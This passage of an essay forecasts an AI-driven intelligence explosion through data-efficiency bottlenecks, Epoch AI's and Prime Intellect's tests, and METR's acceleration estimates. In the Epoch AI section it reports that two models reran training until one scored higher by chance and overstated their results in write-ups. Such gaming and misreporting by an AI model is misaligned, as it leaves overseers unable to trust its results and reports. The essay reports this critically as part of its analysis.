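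The explosion begins roughly when a lab would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Because the two have different strengths, Forethought guesses that together they might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. It assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so ten times the labour makes software progress about three times faster (√10). Computation still grows at its old pace, so the overall speed of progress only doubles.

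At this stage the AI systems would still learn far less efficiently than people. They would make up for it with speed, numbers and broad knowledge, while people would keep doing the parts of research that offer little data to learn from. Forethought expects human-level data efficiency only late in the explosion.

### The bottlenecks

Today's AI systems might need millions of worked examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought argues that labs wouldn't need these examples until after the explosion, when a better learner could learn a job from as few as a person needs. By recording their screens and wearing cameras, 1,000 people in an occupation could capture over 300 years of experience in four months. Companies might refuse to share such data, but Forethought guesses that AI would still learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

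A lack of training data about new techniques could slow the explosion. Models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs that deal with it. If an AI system invented a replacement, none of that material would exist, and an inefficient learner wouldn't learn much from a few papers. AI systems could therefore match people on established techniques but fall behind them on new ones. A lab could have its models write a large and varied set of examples, but that takes computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

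Data quality would also become harder to improve. Labs now get better data by filtering human work or paying experts, but neither helps once AI systems outperform the experts. The systems would have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or attempting problems whose answers they can check.

Forethought concludes that these bottlenecks would slow the explosion without stopping it. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottlenecks, the first step might take six months and the second a month and a half. Progress would still accelerate, and Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

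This conclusion depends on the bottlenecks slowing every step by about the same factor. If they made the first step 1.5 times longer and the second six times longer, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if each new technique had less in common with anything people had written about than the one before. Forethought gives reasons to expect equal slowdowns, but nobody has measured the slowdowns.

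Forethought also accepts that a shortage of computation could very plausibly block the explosion. Some methods help only in larger training runs, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, and computation would grow slowly during an explosion.

One reader of the essay raised a more basic difficulty. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they have to update it from only a few examples. If that takes human-like data efficiency, AI systems would need to have it already in order to invent it. Forethought's partial answer is that no person has ten years' experience with a brand-new technique either, while thousands of AI copies could practise it at once. But practice helps only if the copies can tell which experiments were worth running, and they may lack that judgement without human-like data efficiency.

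### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce systems that are good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed expects AI systems isolated in a data centre to keep improving at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

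Reed thinks better data efficiency can't make up for missing data, and for most jobs the relevant data doesn't exist. Making each example 1,000 times as valuable doesn't help if there are no examples. The web contains millions of programs, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Simulated practice has its own problems. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. He also argues that some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until real people choose. AI systems would have to get it from the real economy.

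Reed is right that every learner needs data, but people start new jobs with almost none and collect it as they work. A machine with human data efficiency could do the same. Reed argues more convincingly that isolated AI researchers might not recognize such a learner, because they would have no realistic problems to test it on. Forethought answers that learning methods usually transfer well even when trained networks don't. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. A lab could develop a method on maths and code, then test it on unfamiliar games or accounting software before trying it on real jobs.

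Learning language from little text is easier to test than learning a job. An automated researcher can train a model on 200 million tokens and measure its loss on unseen text entirely within a data centre. Automated research might therefore close much of the gap for language even if Reed is right about most other skills.

Critics of the *AI 2027* scenario argue that a shortage of data could stall progress before AI systems can run research projects alone. To run a project that may last six months, a system has to learn how early results, failures and advice shape later decisions. Very few full records of this kind of work exist, though finished papers are plentiful. Collecting enough records could take anything from a few years to several decades, depending on how many a model needs and how much it can learn from shorter tasks. The longer estimates are mostly guesswork, because nobody knows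 how many records would be enough. Forethought agrees that the shortage could cause a significant delay.

### Can AI systems invent training methods?

The most relevant test so far comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

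That method comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model gets only a signal of whether its attempt succeeded. With this method, it also gets feedback, such as an error message, and uses it to reassess every token of its attempt. If a token looks like a mistake given the feedback, training makes the model less likely to write that token in the same situation. On programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters matched the final accuracy of a strong existing method after a quarter as many attempts.

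Epoch AI's test is therefore relevant to data efficiency, but the saving is in the model's own attempts, not in human text. A model that made a quarter as many attempts at programming problems would still have been trained on the same trillions of tokens beforehand.

Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. A more generous assessment puts Sol's figure at 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated their methods' success in their write-ups.

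Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several poor results. Implementing a known idea is apparently still difficult for these systems, as is coming up with a new one. But Epoch AI has so far used only one human method as a target, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

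Prime Intellect got a similar result when it ran research agents based on Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Many small refinements to existing methods can add up, but they are less likely than a new method to produce the sudden break in the trend that Forethought expects.

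### How much faster is AI research now?

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was an index combining many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

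METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause. But it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

These findings are about general progress on well-specified tasks. The index doesn't measure how much data a model used, so a lab could raise its score with more reinforcement learning or more examples from experts, without improving data efficiency. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which might be more informative about learning, but Anthropic removed them from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

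General progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI-run research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which labs train to work through problems step by step. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

### What a speed-up does to the date

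If research runs k times faster than before, each calendar year brings k years of ordinary progress. The time to close a gap G becomes

t = ln G / (k × ln r)

where r is the old yearly data multiplier. Doubling the speed squares the multiplier, so a gain of 1.2-fold a year becomes 1.44-fold. The table shows how many years a 100,000-fold gap would take to close.

| Research speed | Old gain of 1.2 a year | Old gain of 1.5 a year | Old gain of 3 a year |
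|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 times faster | 32 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 times faster | 21 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 10 times faster | 6 | 3 | 1 |

METR's figure doesn't translate directly into a row of this table, because overall progress depends on computation as well as on better methods, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computation grows at its old pace, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. The row for a threefold speed-up might then be closest, but only if data efficiency has sped up as much as methods overall, which the public evidence doesn't show.

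Even a constant speed-up may be hard to sustain. Cotra assumes, like Forethought, that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast need 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, and each new one takes more work. Cotra roughly estimates that the labour needed has already risen to about ten times the old level. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost from AI. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

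If the speed-up from AI-run research grew quickly enough, machine learning would match human data efficiency much sooner. If research speed doubled every year, for example, progress that would otherwise take 63 years would take about five and a half, and 28 years of progress would take a little over four. This is why forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend far more on whether the speed-up keeps growing than on its size today.

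Packing ten years of research into one might still not be enough to match human data efficiency. If the data requirement falls 1.2-fold a year, it falls only sixfold in ten years. At 1.5-fold a year the reduction is 58-fold, and at 3-fold it is about 59,000-fold. At the slower rates, AI researchers would have to find a better kind of method, not just repeat the past decade's progress faster.

Faster research also can't raise a method's limit. If the total saving can't exceed a factor of 100, doubling the speed of research only halves the time it takes to reach that limit. No number of AI agents could get past the estimated limit of 5.17 by tuning Kim and colleagues' averaging recipe. They would have to replace the recipe with one that lets a model learn more from each token, and how long that takes depends on whether the agents can produce a kind of idea that has not yet appeared in Epoch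 AI's test.
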